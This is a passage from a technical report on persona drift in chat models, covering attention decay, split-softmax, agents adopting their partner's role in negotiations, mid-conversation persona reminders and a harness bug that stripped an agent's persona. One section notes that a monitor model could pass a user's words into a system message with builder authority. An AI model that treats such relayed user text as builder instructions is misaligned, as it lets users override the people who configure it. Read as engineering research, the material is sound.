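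Li and colleagues explain the steps with an idealised argument. Each token's activation can be pictured as an arrow, and in practice these arrows tend to lie in a narrow cone. In a simplified model that keeps only the attention mechanism, every new arrow is a positive mixture of arrows already in the text. The model's own words therefore stay roughly inside the prompt's original cone, and the share stays flat. The user's words come from outside the cone and widen it.

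The argument also says how fast the prompt loses ground. If the prompt's cone has d₁ dimensions and the cone of the whole conversation has d₂, the prompt's part of the total shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^(d₂ − d₁)

where ε is a small number for how far arrows may stray from their cone. With ε = 0.1, three extra dimensions would shrink it about a thousandfold.

This argument correctly predicts the shape of the curve but not its size. The volume of a cone is not the same as attention, and the argument leaves out how the arrows are spread within the cone. In a related result, random user tokens are certain to fill the whole space only when there are more than four times as many of them as the space has dimensions. For Llama 2 70B, that is over 32,000 tokens, eight times the model's context window.

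#### Split-softmax

If the model pays too little attention to the prompt, one remedy is to make it pay more. Li and colleagues did this with split-softmax, which changes the weights at every step and needs no training:

- for tokens in the system prompt, α′ = α · π^k / π
- for all other tokens, α′ = α · (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

The prompt's share rises from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and the weights still add up to 1. At k = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values of k raise the share more.

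Suppose that the prompt's share is 0.25 early in a conversation and 0.04 later, and that k is 0.5, which means taking the square root:

| | Share before | Share after | Weights on the prompt | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.25 | 0.50 | × 2 | × 0.67 |
| Late | 0.04 | 0.20 | × 5 | × 0.83 |

The boost is larger when the prompt's share is small. With the method, that share falls to two fifths of its early value, compared with less than a sixth without it.

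Forcing attention onto the prompt also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. When both methods lowered the score equally, split-softmax kept the model to its prompt at least as well as repeating the prompt before the user's messages. Split-softmax did better in the early rounds but worse in the later ones.

Split-softmax increases attention to the prompt, which might improve compliance even if something other than attention decay caused the drift. Its success therefore doesn't prove that attention decay is the cause. Li and colleagues themselves call attention decay a hypothesis and note that they observed only that it occurs alongside the drift.

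#### Later evidence

Researchers have since found more evidence for the drift, but none of the results below singles out attention as the cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which tests remedies on simulated students, summarises several of these studies. Among them, Robinette and colleagues found that compliance fell as conversations grew longer in several kinds of model, and Yan and colleagues found that models gradually lost track of a user's constraints and returned to their defaults. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and found drift in long coding sessions too.

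In the same summary, Patel and colleagues come closer to a mechanism by arguing that attention has no executive control, meaning that it can't strengthen its focus on a task as distractions increase. This would explain why a growing conversation is a problem, but it would apply to any kind of distraction, so it doesn't support length itself over the other causes.

The 100-round study suggests that length alone doesn't explain the fading. The persona faded faster in conversations made up of requests than in interviews, even when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of tokens. Attention could still be part of the explanation if a recipe draws more of it away from the prompt than a childhood memory does, but then the effect would depend on content as well as length. Lu and colleagues likewise found that movement along the Assistant Axis depended on the topic.

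### Imitation of the model's own replies

A model may also pick up the style of its own earlier replies. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 Gemma and Llama models replace one of the two speakers in existing dialogues after five human turns. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and lessons for English learners. On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier lines of the speaker it replaced more than those of the other speaker, and the original human reply showed much the same pattern.

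These were other people's lines, and the models had no persona to keep. But a model that copies the habits of whoever held its role before presumably also copies its own earlier habits, as the persona selection account predicts.

A constructed example shows how this can look like a fading prompt. Suppose that Callum slips into the assistant's manner 2% of the time after a reply in character, but 90% of the time after a reply that was itself a slip. The chance that reply number n is a slip is then:

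(1/6) · (1 − 0.88^n)

The rate of slips out of character starts at 2%, reaches 8% by the fifth reply and 12% by the tenth, and levels off just below 17%. Slips become eight times as common even though the prompt's influence doesn't change.

Imitation can also protect a persona. Fifty good texts from Callum give the model far more examples of how he writes than the five in his prompt. Imitation alone preserves whatever is already in the conversation, so something else has to cause the first slip.

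### Competing tasks

Requests are the obvious source of the first slips. A model playing Gaston that is asked about shortbread has to stay in character while explaining it, and its training has mainly rewarded the explaining. Some requests in the 100-round study were also worded for a chatbot, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?" Many questions like these put direct pressure on the model to answer as an AI, in addition to any effect of the tasks.

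This pull could be temporary. The model's position on the Assistant Axis depended more on the latest message than on its previous position. If only the latest message mattered, a character would recover as soon as the user stopped asking for recipes.

The personality interviews suggest that the effect lasts. The model answered the same questions after a history of requests and after a history of interview questions, and its answers were closer to its default after the requests. But the two histories mostly didn't differ significantly in how far the answers were from the character's own profile. A lasting effect would also be consistent with the model imitating its earlier turns, because the history of requests is full of its own helpful answers.

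The persona prompt may have made the conflict worse by telling the model to "respond thoughtfully and elaborate where appropriate", which is how an assistant responds. A persona that can refuse a task in character, as Callum can because he knows nothing about boilers, may fade less when asked to do one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Convergence on the partner

People adapt to the way others speak, and models often adapt more. In the experiment by Blevins and colleagues, the models matched the length of the previous message significantly more closely than the original human replies did in 62.5% of the comparisons, and reused its words more in 79.2%. Chat models generally did this less than base models. This adaptation could help a flatmate persona, because someone who texts in lowercase, six words at a time, gives the model a good example to follow.

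#### Taking over the other role

When two models talk to each other, they can converge much further. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate as customer and seller over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, and included a few medical consultations for comparison. Each agent had its own goals and private information. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, and the hotel's agent accepted it without mentioning the switch.

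Echoing occurs when an agent gives up its assigned identity and takes on its partner's. In one study of more than 2,500 conversations, the rate ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Echoing typically appeared after the agent had taken seven or more turns. Reasoning models still echoed in about 33% of conversations, whether they reasoned a little or a lot, compared with 38% for other models. Prompting customer agents to represent only their own interests reduced echoing but didn't eliminate it.

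About 93% of the conversations ended in a deal, which is the usual measure of success. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those conversations, so every case they found counted as a success by that measure.

Echoing may involve more than imitating the partner. Customers did it more than sellers, whereas simple mirroring should affect both sides about equally. A hotel agent is polite, well informed and keen to help, much like the default assistant. A customer who starts to sound like the hotel may therefore be copying its partner or falling back on its training, and we can't tell which from these conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly suggest that the training data may contain more of the company's side.

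#### Attractor states

Convergence also happens when models have no service role to return to. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) set up 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, pairing a model with either a copy of itself or a different model. They mapped every reply to a point in a space where similar texts lie close together.

When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out alike but ended in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. They appeared even when neither side had a position to defend, so the debating roles didn't create them. In 2025, Anthropic reported an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4 talked with itself. In more than 90% of these conversations, it moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to messages made up of symbols.

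With two different models, Ko and Geiping measured how much closer the endpoints came:

C = 1 − (distance when the models debate each other) / (distance when each debates itself)

Across 17 pairs, the models closed an average of 23.6% of the distance between them, so they became more similar but remained distinguishable. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart.

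Some models were also influenced more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, and other models passed on their habit of flattery. When assigned a position, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften it, while Grok kept to its side. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it.

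However, the endpoints moved more sideways than towards the partner. The sideways shift was about 0.8 of the distance between the two models' usual endpoints. Some of this must be ordinary variation, because two replies on the same topic never land on the same point. Even so, copying the partner accounts for only part of what changes in such a conversation.

### Telling the causes apart

All these causes predict that a persona fades with time, so another curve that slopes downwards won't decide between them. It would be more useful to take a conversation in which the persona has faded, change one thing about the history and ask the same question again:

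| Suspected cause | Change to the history | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention decay | Add many rounds of small talk, all in character | The persona fades even so |
| Imitation of its own replies | Rewrite the model's slips as lines in character, at the same length | The persona comes back |
| Competing tasks | Replace the requests with small talk and keep the replies equally long and equally in character | The persona comes back |
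| Convergence on the partner | Give the partner a strong manner unlike both the persona and the assistant, such as a pirate's | The persona starts to sound like a pirate |

Programmers can already make all of these changes by editing the conversation history. The small-talk test is probably the most informative, because attention decay predicts that the persona will fade there and imitation predicts the opposite.

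*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking a character the same questions before and during a conversation, then computing how much the meaning of the answers has changed. This detects change but not its direction. A character might start to sound more like the assistant, start to sound more like his conversation partner, or cheer up because his flatmate ordered pizza, and all three would count as drift. A better score would compare each answer with the persona's original answer, the default model's answer and the partner's answer to the same question.

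The causes can also work together, so one cause alone is unlikely to explain the fading. A request might cause the first slip out of character, the model might repeat the slip by imitating its earlier replies, and the prompt might by then have too little influence to correct it.

### Models and people as partners

Much of this evidence comes from conversations between models, so it may exaggerate the drift a person would see. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that people keep a conversation grounded. A human receptionist would probably object if a customer began to speak for the hotel, but the model accepted the deal. Flatmates would object too, perhaps by asking "why are you talking like that?" Two models can also amplify each other's habits, with each sending back a slightly stronger version.

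A simulated user also tends to write more formally than a person, and often at greater length. A persona that starts to match this style becomes more like the assistant, and the longer messages fill the context sooner. In the self-chat test of Li and colleagues, the partner was a copy of the same model, so both sides tended towards the same default behaviour, whatever it was.

Conversations between two agents negotiating over a hotel room may also understate how much a persona fades with real users. Real users change the subject, paste in an email that needs a reply and ask whether they are talking to a bot. The agents rarely do these things, so their conversations may leave out the requests that weakened personas most in the 100-round study.

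Luz de Araujo and colleagues prepared all the user's messages in advance instead of having a second model play the user. This keeps the user from picking up the model's style, but it also means the user can't react to what the model says. After Gaston explains shortbread, the next message asks about Haiti or the best dog breed, and the user never laughs at his jokes or tells him he sounds odd. A person who enjoyed the character would presumably encourage it, so the persona may decline more steeply in this setup than in a friendly chat.

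Their conversations were also longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs. For most users, the drop by round 7 therefore matters more than anything that happens at round 100. A flatmate or companion persona is an exception, because the same conversation may go on for months. No experiment described here has tracked a persona's conversation with a real person for that long.

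## Restating the persona during the conversation

When a persona fades, its description is usually still at the top of the conversation, far above the point where the model is writing. A program can repeat that description, or insert something shorter, just before the next reply. Unlike steering or split-softmax, this needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with models available only through a company's servers.

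### The loop

A program that restates a persona repeats four steps:

1. After each reply, look at the last few, for example the last four.
2. Decide whether to step in. On a fixed schedule, the program steps in every fourth reply, say. With a drift trigger, it scores the recent replies and steps in only if the score has moved too far from a target.
3. Insert a text after the other person's latest message and have the model reply.
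4. Remove the text afterwards or leave it in the history.

The inserted text can take three forms. These constructed examples are for Callum, the tired flatmate:

| Inserted text | Example |
|---|---|
| Reinjection, the full persona text again | "As a reminder of your persona: You're Callum, 26, a line cook..." and so on, down to the last sample text |
| Reminder, which tells the model to recall its persona without repeating it | "Remember the persona in your system prompt and keep texting the way he would." |
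| Targeted correction, which names the behaviour that has drifted | "Your last three texts had capitals and full stops. Text in lowercase, in under 12 words." |

A programmer can write a reinjection or a reminder before the conversation starts, but a targeted correction usually has to wait until a fault is detected, either by code that counts capital letters or by a second model that reads the replies.

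### A test on simulated students

Leins and colleagues compared all three in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. One model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and another played the friend. ADHD suits such a test because its diagnostic criteria describe visible behaviour, such as losing focus partway through a task or interrupting people. The student persona had a stronger and a weaker version, whose prompts differed only in words such as "often" and "sometimes".

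Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each side. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated the student on 18 items from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, a clinical questionnaire with a form for observers. Each item scores 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 54. The judges saw only those four turns, not the persona prompt. Averaging their ratings gave seven scores per conversation.

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student and served as judges. DeepSeek also played the friend. Six conditions, four models, two strengths and 25 repetitions gave 1,200 conversations.

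On the fixed schedule, the program inserted a text after the second, fourth and sixth scores. With the drift trigger, it inserted one after any score from the second to the sixth that differed from the first by about 4.3 points or more. The researchers tested targeted corrections only with the trigger. For these, DeepSeek acted as a monitor. It received the persona, the last four turns and a table comparing the first and current ratings on each item, and wrote two to four sentences about what the student should show more or less of. Every inserted text applied to only one reply, and the friend never saw it.

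| Inserted text | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in later decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | On drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Reinjection | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Reinjection | On drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted correction | On drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All five interventions slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The last column covers only the period after the second score, because an inserted text could have no effect before then. In that period, the student without any intervention lost 2.39 points per score, and the one with targeted corrections lost 0.32.

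The 87% figure therefore excludes the steepest part of the fall. At 0.32 points per score, the student with targeted corrections lost about 1.6 of its 7.7 points in the later period. It lost the other six before the first correction could have any effect. Over the whole conversation, this student lost about 61% less than the one without any intervention, still a far better result than the other methods achieved. Someone building a persona should probably start correcting it before the eighth turn.

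#### A short-lived effect

The effect of the inserted texts seems to fade almost at once. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between two measurements if a reinjection came between them and fell by 5.2 if none did. With reminders, it fell by 0.6 points if a reminder came between the measurements and by 4.8 if none did. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the steep early fall happened before any text was inserted and so counts among the intervals without one.

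Each interval contained two replies from the student, and the model received the inserted text only for the first. That reply stayed in the conversation history as a recent example of the character, but there was still a large drop in the next interval without an inserted text. If models mainly copied their own recent replies, the example should have helped more.

Leins and colleagues also tried five insertions instead of three in separate runs. At the sixth score, which came right after an insertion only in the five-insertion runs, those runs led by 3.4 points with reminders and 4.6 with reinjections. At the last score, which came right after an insertion in both sets of runs, they led by only 1.3 and 0.3 points. Each insertion apparently raises the score briefly without stopping the underlying decline. The last scores in the table therefore make the fixed schedule look more effective than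 it is, because they come right after an insertion.

Nobody left the texts in the history in this experiment, so it can't show whether a reinjection would last longer if it stayed there.

#### Timing and content

Restating the persona only after detecting drift worked no better overall than restating it on a fixed schedule, and it took more insertions. The typical conversation with a trigger had four reinjections or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A trigger acts only after the persona has slipped, and this one was very sensitive. Without intervention, the score fell by about eight points between the first two measurements, nearly twice the trigger's threshold. A trigger could be more selective with a persona that fades more slowly.

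Reinjection worked somewhat better than reminders when Leins and colleagues pooled all the conversations, but the difference wasn't significant for either strength of persona separately. For the milder persona, reminders didn't significantly slow the decline. One plausible reason is that the model still has to find the description after a reminder and work out how it applies, which may be harder when the character's traits are subtle. Callum's prompt is short, so there's little reason to use a reminder instead of the full text.

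### How far to trust the targeted result

The advantage of targeted corrections was large and appeared for both strengths of persona. But the comparison was exploratory, and the monitor had the unusual benefit of working from the same 18 items that the judges used to score the result. If the monitor prompts the student to show more restlessness and the student mentions fidgeting, the score goes up whether or not the portrayal is more convincing.

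The monitor also differed from the other methods in several ways. It had access to the recent conversation and a rating for each symptom, and it wrote new text each time. The researchers didn't test these differences separately, nor did they test a targeted correction on a fixed schedule. A plain sentence written in advance might have achieved much of the same effect.

The monitor had the persona prompt, but its target rating for each symptom came from the student's first four turns. If the student's symptoms were too mild in those turns, the corrections could have kept them too mild.

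The judges agreed closely with each other (0.97 for their averaged ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were all language models, and no clinician or teacher checked their ratings. The study also had no human conversations for comparison. The judges could score only what they saw in four turns, and a real student might describe losing their homework early on and have less to say about it later. Some of the fall from 27.5 to 7.6 could be because the persona had fewer symptoms left to report, although the friend was instructed to keep asking about lectures, group work and homework.

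Leins and colleagues recommend reinjecting the persona on a fixed schedule as a simple starting point. That seems right, since it needs no monitor and did about as well as the triggered version.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) take a more hopeful view of drift in *Drift No More?*. They had three open models play shop or airline customers in τ-bench, a test environment where each simulated customer has a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. In one of the two conditions they compared, a program restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

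They measured drift by comparing each model with GPT-4.1, which received the same history and the customer's original goal. At turn t, the divergence is:

D(t) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for a possible next token y, p(y) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is 0 if the two models make identical predictions. An LLM judge also rated from 1 to 5 how well each message fitted the customer's profile, goal and situation.

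| Model | Divergence without reminders | With reminders | Judge's score without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

These reminders contained the goal, so they were closer to what this report calls short reinjections. They reduced divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the judge's scores by more, though in some cases the drift later resumed. Even without the reminders, divergence stayed within a narrow range.

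Dongre and colleagues explain this with a simple equation for the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t) + noise

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to be followed by a fall, and the average change is zero at the level −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates were 29.2 for a and −1.43 for b, which put this level at 20.4. With reminders, it was 17.6. These figures are on a larger scale than those in the table, probably because they come from a second task, in which the model rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user pushed for a chattier style. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, so by these estimates reminders don't help every model.

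A negative b is also weak evidence that drift levels off. If divergence rises very slowly but varies a lot from turn to turn, an unusually high value will still usually be followed by a lower one, and b will come out near −1. The rewriting task lasts eight turns, which gives only seven changes for telling a flat line from a slowly rising one. With reminders, b for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which doesn't describe a stable level at all, because the equation then makes each deviation from the supposed level 1.44 times as large as the one before, and on the opposite side. The flat curves are better evidence, but they are short.

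The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Leins and colleagues compared a student with the same student earlier in the conversation, while Dongre and colleagues compared a customer with GPT-4.1 at the same point. If GPT-4.1 would have drifted in the same direction, the divergence could stay constant while both models' personas weakened.

The conversations also differed. An airline's agent keeps asking about flights and dates, which brings the customer back to the goal. The student's friend asks about the school day but doesn't restate the persona. Leins and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but didn't test it. Their student's decline also slowed after the first interval, so it might have levelled off in a longer conversation.

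### Where to put the text

The place of an inserted text affects how much authority it has, how long it lasts and what it costs. Anthropic's current interface for programmers allows several options:

| Place | Whose instruction the model takes it for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The opening system prompt, rewritten | The builder's | The rest of the conversation |
| A system message added late | The builder's | Until a later one overrides it |
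| A user message | The user's | As long as it stays in the history |
| A one-turn system message | The builder's | Until the next user message |
| A prefilled start of the reply | Nobody's, since the model takes the words for its own | That reply, and later ones if the words stay in the history |

Rewriting the opening prompt is the least useful way to restore a fading persona, because the prompt stays far from the next reply. It also interferes with caching, in which the provider stores the part of a conversation it has already processed and charges less to read it again. The stored part must match exactly from the beginning, so changing one sentence at the top makes all of it unusable.

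A system message sent mid-conversation avoids this. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, such a message takes precedence over the opening prompt and earlier system messages if they conflict. It has to come directly after a user's message, which is where the restated persona belongs anyway. Amazon's cloud service also offers the feature, and AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* lists refreshing important context as one use. Amazon lists Claude Sonnet 5 as a supported model but Anthropic doesn't, so it's worth trying a request first.

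The wording also matters, because Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user. Anthropic advises stating what has changed instead of telling Claude to ignore the user. For Callum, "you've just got in and you don't know how boilers work" should therefore work better than "ignore any request for help".

Leins and colleagues may have put their interventions in user messages because these work with every chat model. They put "System:" in front of the text, but on Claude this label doesn't give a user message the authority of a real system message. Their interventions might have worked better as system messages, though nobody has compared the two for personas.

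If a monitor writes the system message, it can give a user's request the builder's authority. The user may have written something like "tell Callum to explain the boiler properly", and the monitor, which reads the user's messages, may repeat that in its correction. A program should at least keep the monitor from quoting the user.

#### Messages that last one turn

On recent Claude models, requests may fail if the program inserts a text for one reply and then deletes it from the history. The history includes blocks that represent the model's reasoning. The program must send these blocks back unchanged, and each is valid only if everything before it is unchanged too. Deleting an old reinjection therefore invalidates all the reasoning after it.

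Anthropic has a setting for this, which was still in beta in November 2026. The programmer marks a system message to last until the next user message. After that, the message stays in the program's list, but the model no longer receives it and it costs nothing. The inserted texts in the student experiment worked in much the same way. The program must keep sending the expired message unchanged, because leaving it out counts as an edit.

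#### Prefilling

In 2024, Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character* recommended a different method for long conversations, in which the programmer wrote the first words of the reply and Claude continued from there. In its example, a career coach's reply began with "[Joe from AI Career Coach Co.]". Because a model continues the text it is given, a reply that starts with Joe's name should keep sounding like him. A 2025 version, *Keep Claude in character with role prompting and prefilling*, still recommended such a tag.

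This no longer works on current Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a request that ends with a partly written reply returns an error from Claude 4.6 onwards. For very long conversations, it suggests moving such reminders into the user's turn. The section on staying in character in Anthropic's *Increase output consistency* now covers only the system prompt and prepared responses to likely situations. Elsewhere, the page still recommends prefilling to control the format of a reply, so a programmer who follows it with a new model will get the error.

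Older Claude models still accept prefilled replies. With an open model, a programmer controls the whole text that the model continues and can start Callum's reply with "nah" or "[Callum, half asleep]", then remove the tag before sending the reply. The newest Claude models also still accept complete sample replies earlier in the conversation, since only an unfinished last reply causes the error.

### What repetition costs

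Suppose that a persona takes 600 tokens and a program inserts it before every fourth reply in a conversation of 100 replies. That makes 25 copies, before replies 4, 8 and so on up to 100. If each copy disappears after one reply, the model reads each of them once:

25 × 600 = 15,000 tokens

If the copies stay, the model reads each one again for every later reply. It reads the first copy 97 times, the second 93 times and the last one once:

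(97 + 93 + … + 1) × 600 = 1,225 × 600 = 735,000 tokens

Leaving the copies in therefore takes 49 times as many tokens. The original prompt adds another 60,000 in both cases.

The difference in price is smaller if caching works. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, the Korean edition of its prompting guide for that model, prices cached text at $0.25 per million tokens. This is 2.5% of the normal input price, so the normal price is $10 per million.

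| Copies of the persona | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed after one reply | 15,000 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Left in the history | 735,000 | $7.35 | $0.33 |

These sums cover only the inserted copies, not any charge for storing text in the cache. They also assume that the cache is still available at each reply. Text has to match a recent request to be read from the cache, so a flatmate's reply the next morning may well be billed at the full price.

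For short texts like Callum's, the effect on the history may matter more than the money. If both flatmates write about 15 tokens at a time, 100 exchanges come to 3,000 tokens, while 25 copies of the persona come to 15,000. Most of the history would then be descriptions of Callum. This could keep him in character, since the description is never far away, or it could make him mention his double shift in every text. There is little evidence on the effect of leaving old copies in the history, so removing them is the safer choice.

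A reminder of about 25 tokens takes very little computation. Twenty-five reminders come to 625 tokens if the program removes them and about 31,000 if it doesn't. With targeted corrections, most of the computation goes into finding the fault. In the student experiment, the judges filled in 28 questionnaires per conversation, two for every reply from the student. A builder would want a check that takes less computation, such as a single judge or a few lines of code.

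### Correcting a run of questions

Questions suit a targeted correction well, because a program can count them. Suppose that Callum should ask a question in one text out of five but has slipped into ending nine out of ten with a question or an offer. The program looks at his last four texts. If each text is independent of the others, the chance that it steps in is:

| The program steps in when | Callum at 1 in 5 | Callum at 9 in 10 |
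|---|---|---|
| At least two of the four ask or offer something | 18% | over 99% |
| At least three do | 2.7% | 95% |
| All four do | 0.2% | 66% |

Three out of four is a reasonable threshold. It detects the habit quickly and rarely interferes when Callum is asking roughly as many questions as he should.

In this constructed case, his last four texts ended with "you ok?", "did you ring him?", "what you having?" and "want me to save you some?" The flatmate has just written that the landlord will come on Thursday. The program, or a monitor model, inserts this text for one reply:

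> You've ended your last four texts with a question or an offer. You're on the sofa with cold pasta and can hardly keep your eyes open. React to the landlord coming on Thursday, in a few lowercase words, and stop there. If you can't tell what your flatmate means, you can still ask.

The first sentence describes the fault without quoting the phrases, because quoting a forbidden word can occasionally make the model more likely to use it. The second gives Callum a reason to stop. The third tells the model what to write instead, as Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises when it recommends saying what Claude should do rather than what it shouldn't. The last still allows the questions a flatmate needs to ask. A suitable reply would be "thursday. so four more cold showers".

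Leins and colleagues measured signs of ADHD, not how often the student asked questions. They instructed the simulated friend to ask open questions, so the student had little need to ask any. We therefore can't use their 87% to estimate how many of Callum's questions a correction would remove.

It does suggest that one correction won't be enough, because the four texts with questions are still in the history and the correction is gone after the next reply. Cutting the questions out of the stored texts would leave the flatmate's "no thanks, already ate" answering an offer that is no longer there. It is better to catch the questions before sending them, as the check on single replies does, and to use the correction when that check keeps finding the same fault.

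A useful experiment would give every version of Callum the same number of insertions and vary only the text: the full persona, a general reminder, a prewritten line about questions, or a correction from a monitor. The important comparison is between the prewritten line and the correction, because it would show whether the monitor adds anything. People should judge the conversations without knowing which version they are reading.

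## Keeping the persona when a session is resumed or summarised

Restating a persona only works if the program still has the description and sends it to the model. In a chat that lasts weeks, the program restarts and the history outgrows the model's context. The program can then lose the description even though it has saved every message the character sent.

Programmers call the software that stores a conversation, builds each request and runs any tools a harness. The harness rebuilds the whole text for every reply, and it may treat each part differently:

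| Part of the text | What the harness may do with it | What Callum can lose |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Send it with every request, or only with the first | His name, his job and his ignorance of boilers |
| Old messages | Drop them | The row about the stolen pasta |
| Old messages | Replace them with a summary (compaction) | His way of texting |
| Recent messages | Send them unchanged | Nothing, though any slips stay in too |

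*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) describes a voice companion for older adults that rebuilds its context on every turn, always in the same order. The context includes the selected persona, a guide to the conversation and seven blocks of memory. The program reads four of the blocks directly from storage and chooses the contents of the other three by their similarity to what the person has just said.

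Putting the persona into the summary is riskier, because the harness will later summarise that summary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising can gradually change the strength of a stored preference. In a constructed example, "Callum can't stand phone calls" becomes "Callum dislikes phone calls" and then "Callum prefers to text". A model given only the last version would probably play a Callum who answers the phone. The harness should therefore keep the persona's description out of the text it summarises.

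### The agent called Paul

In February 2026, an AI agent named Paul answered an ordinary greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else. It also said it couldn't message the user on Discord, the chat service they were using. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent's next message sounded like Paul again. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the cause in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

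Paul ran around the clock on Claude Opus 4.5. At intervals, the harness sent it a "heartbeat", an automated message telling it to check whether anything needed attention, and Paul replied with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing did. A run of these checks came just before the failure, but they had not gradually crowded out the persona, as was first hypothesised. With the persona in the system prompt throughout, Fraile Navarro saw no failure in 46 tests, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation.

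The cause was in the harness, which attached the persona to the command that started a session but not to the commands that resumed it. Every message after the first counted as a resumption. Fraile Navarro recorded the requests sent to Claude and found that the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The missing 17,176 characters contained the persona, the instructions for the checks and the information about Discord. The 21-message history was intact.

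The main experiment compared sending the persona on every turn with sending it only on the first. After 1, 3, 7 or 15 automated checks, each session received the greeting from the original incident. A session failed if the model replied with the acknowledgement meant for the checks, didn't recognise the Discord conversation or treated Paul as someone else. None of the 20 sessions with the persona on every turn failed, compared with 37 of the 40 that had it only on the first.

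The number of checks had little effect on whether a session failed: all ten sessions failed after one check, and seven of ten failed after seven. It did change how they failed. After one check, half the replies were just the acknowledgement, while after fifteen, every session produced a reply that treated Paul as another party.

Many of these failures would have been hard for users to notice. The harness deleted acknowledgements from the beginning and end of each reply before delivering it, and delivered nothing if no other text remained. Nine of the 37 failed replies would not have been delivered at all, and 19 of the other 28 would have reached the user without the acknowledgement that was their most obvious sign of a fault.

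When Fraile Navarro sent the persona again, the model went back to speaking as Paul. It did so in 10 of 10 sessions with the full prompt restored for the test message, and in another 10 of 10 with a restored prompt that no longer mentioned Discord. In five further sessions, the prompt included the persona at the start, omitted it on the next turn and included it again on the one after. The model returned to speaking as Paul in all five.

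But losing the system prompt did not always remove the persona. When the earlier conversation was a human exchange full of Paul's character instead of an automated check, the model treated Paul as someone else in 0 of 20 sessions. This fits the persona selection account, in which Paul's own talk is much stronger evidence that Paul is speaking than a bare acknowledgement is. However, the two conditions differed in both who was writing and what they wrote about, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

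The harness, OpenClaw, now sends the persona on every turn by default, although the old behaviour is still available as an option. Users of other harnesses have reported similarly losing the persona when they resume a session. Reinserting the persona on a schedule, as in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, might have limited the damage, but the persona could still have been missing until the next insertion.

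### A persona in the history and a persona that speaks

The user's objection seemed to return Paul to normal conversation in the original incident, but the same message did so in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. In one of the others, the agent thought the objection was part of someone else's chat, "a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me".

Fraile Navarro then asked agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" and compared their answers with those of agents that had received the persona on every turn:

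| Who speaks in the answer | Apparently recovered | Persona on every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Paul, who mentions running on Claude | 1 | 17 |
| Claude, who mentions Paul as a role or label | 4 | 0 |
| Claude, with no claim to be Paul | 13 | 0 |

Only 1 of 18 recovered agents still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 in the comparison group. The other 17 recovered agents could chat normally and had all of Paul's earlier messages in context, but they used "I" to mean Claude. Fraile Navarro describes this as the difference between a represented identity, which is present in the text, and an enacted one, which the model speaks as.

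The categories in the table were chosen after the experiment because coders had disagreed about how to classify answers that named both Paul and the model. Under the categories chosen beforehand, the result was 0 of 18 versus 15 of 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the change.

In a further test, the greeting left out Paul's name. None of the ten agents without the persona spoke of Paul as someone else, and their replies looked normal. When asked directly who they were, all ten said they were Claude, so the name had revealed the problem in the earlier tests but had not caused it.

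The Callum persona could fail in the same way. If the harness stopped sending his prompt, the model could still copy his lowercase style from fifty earlier texts, and his flatmate might not notice for days. But the model would no longer see the line saying he knows nothing about boilers, so it might fully answer the next question about the pressure gauge.

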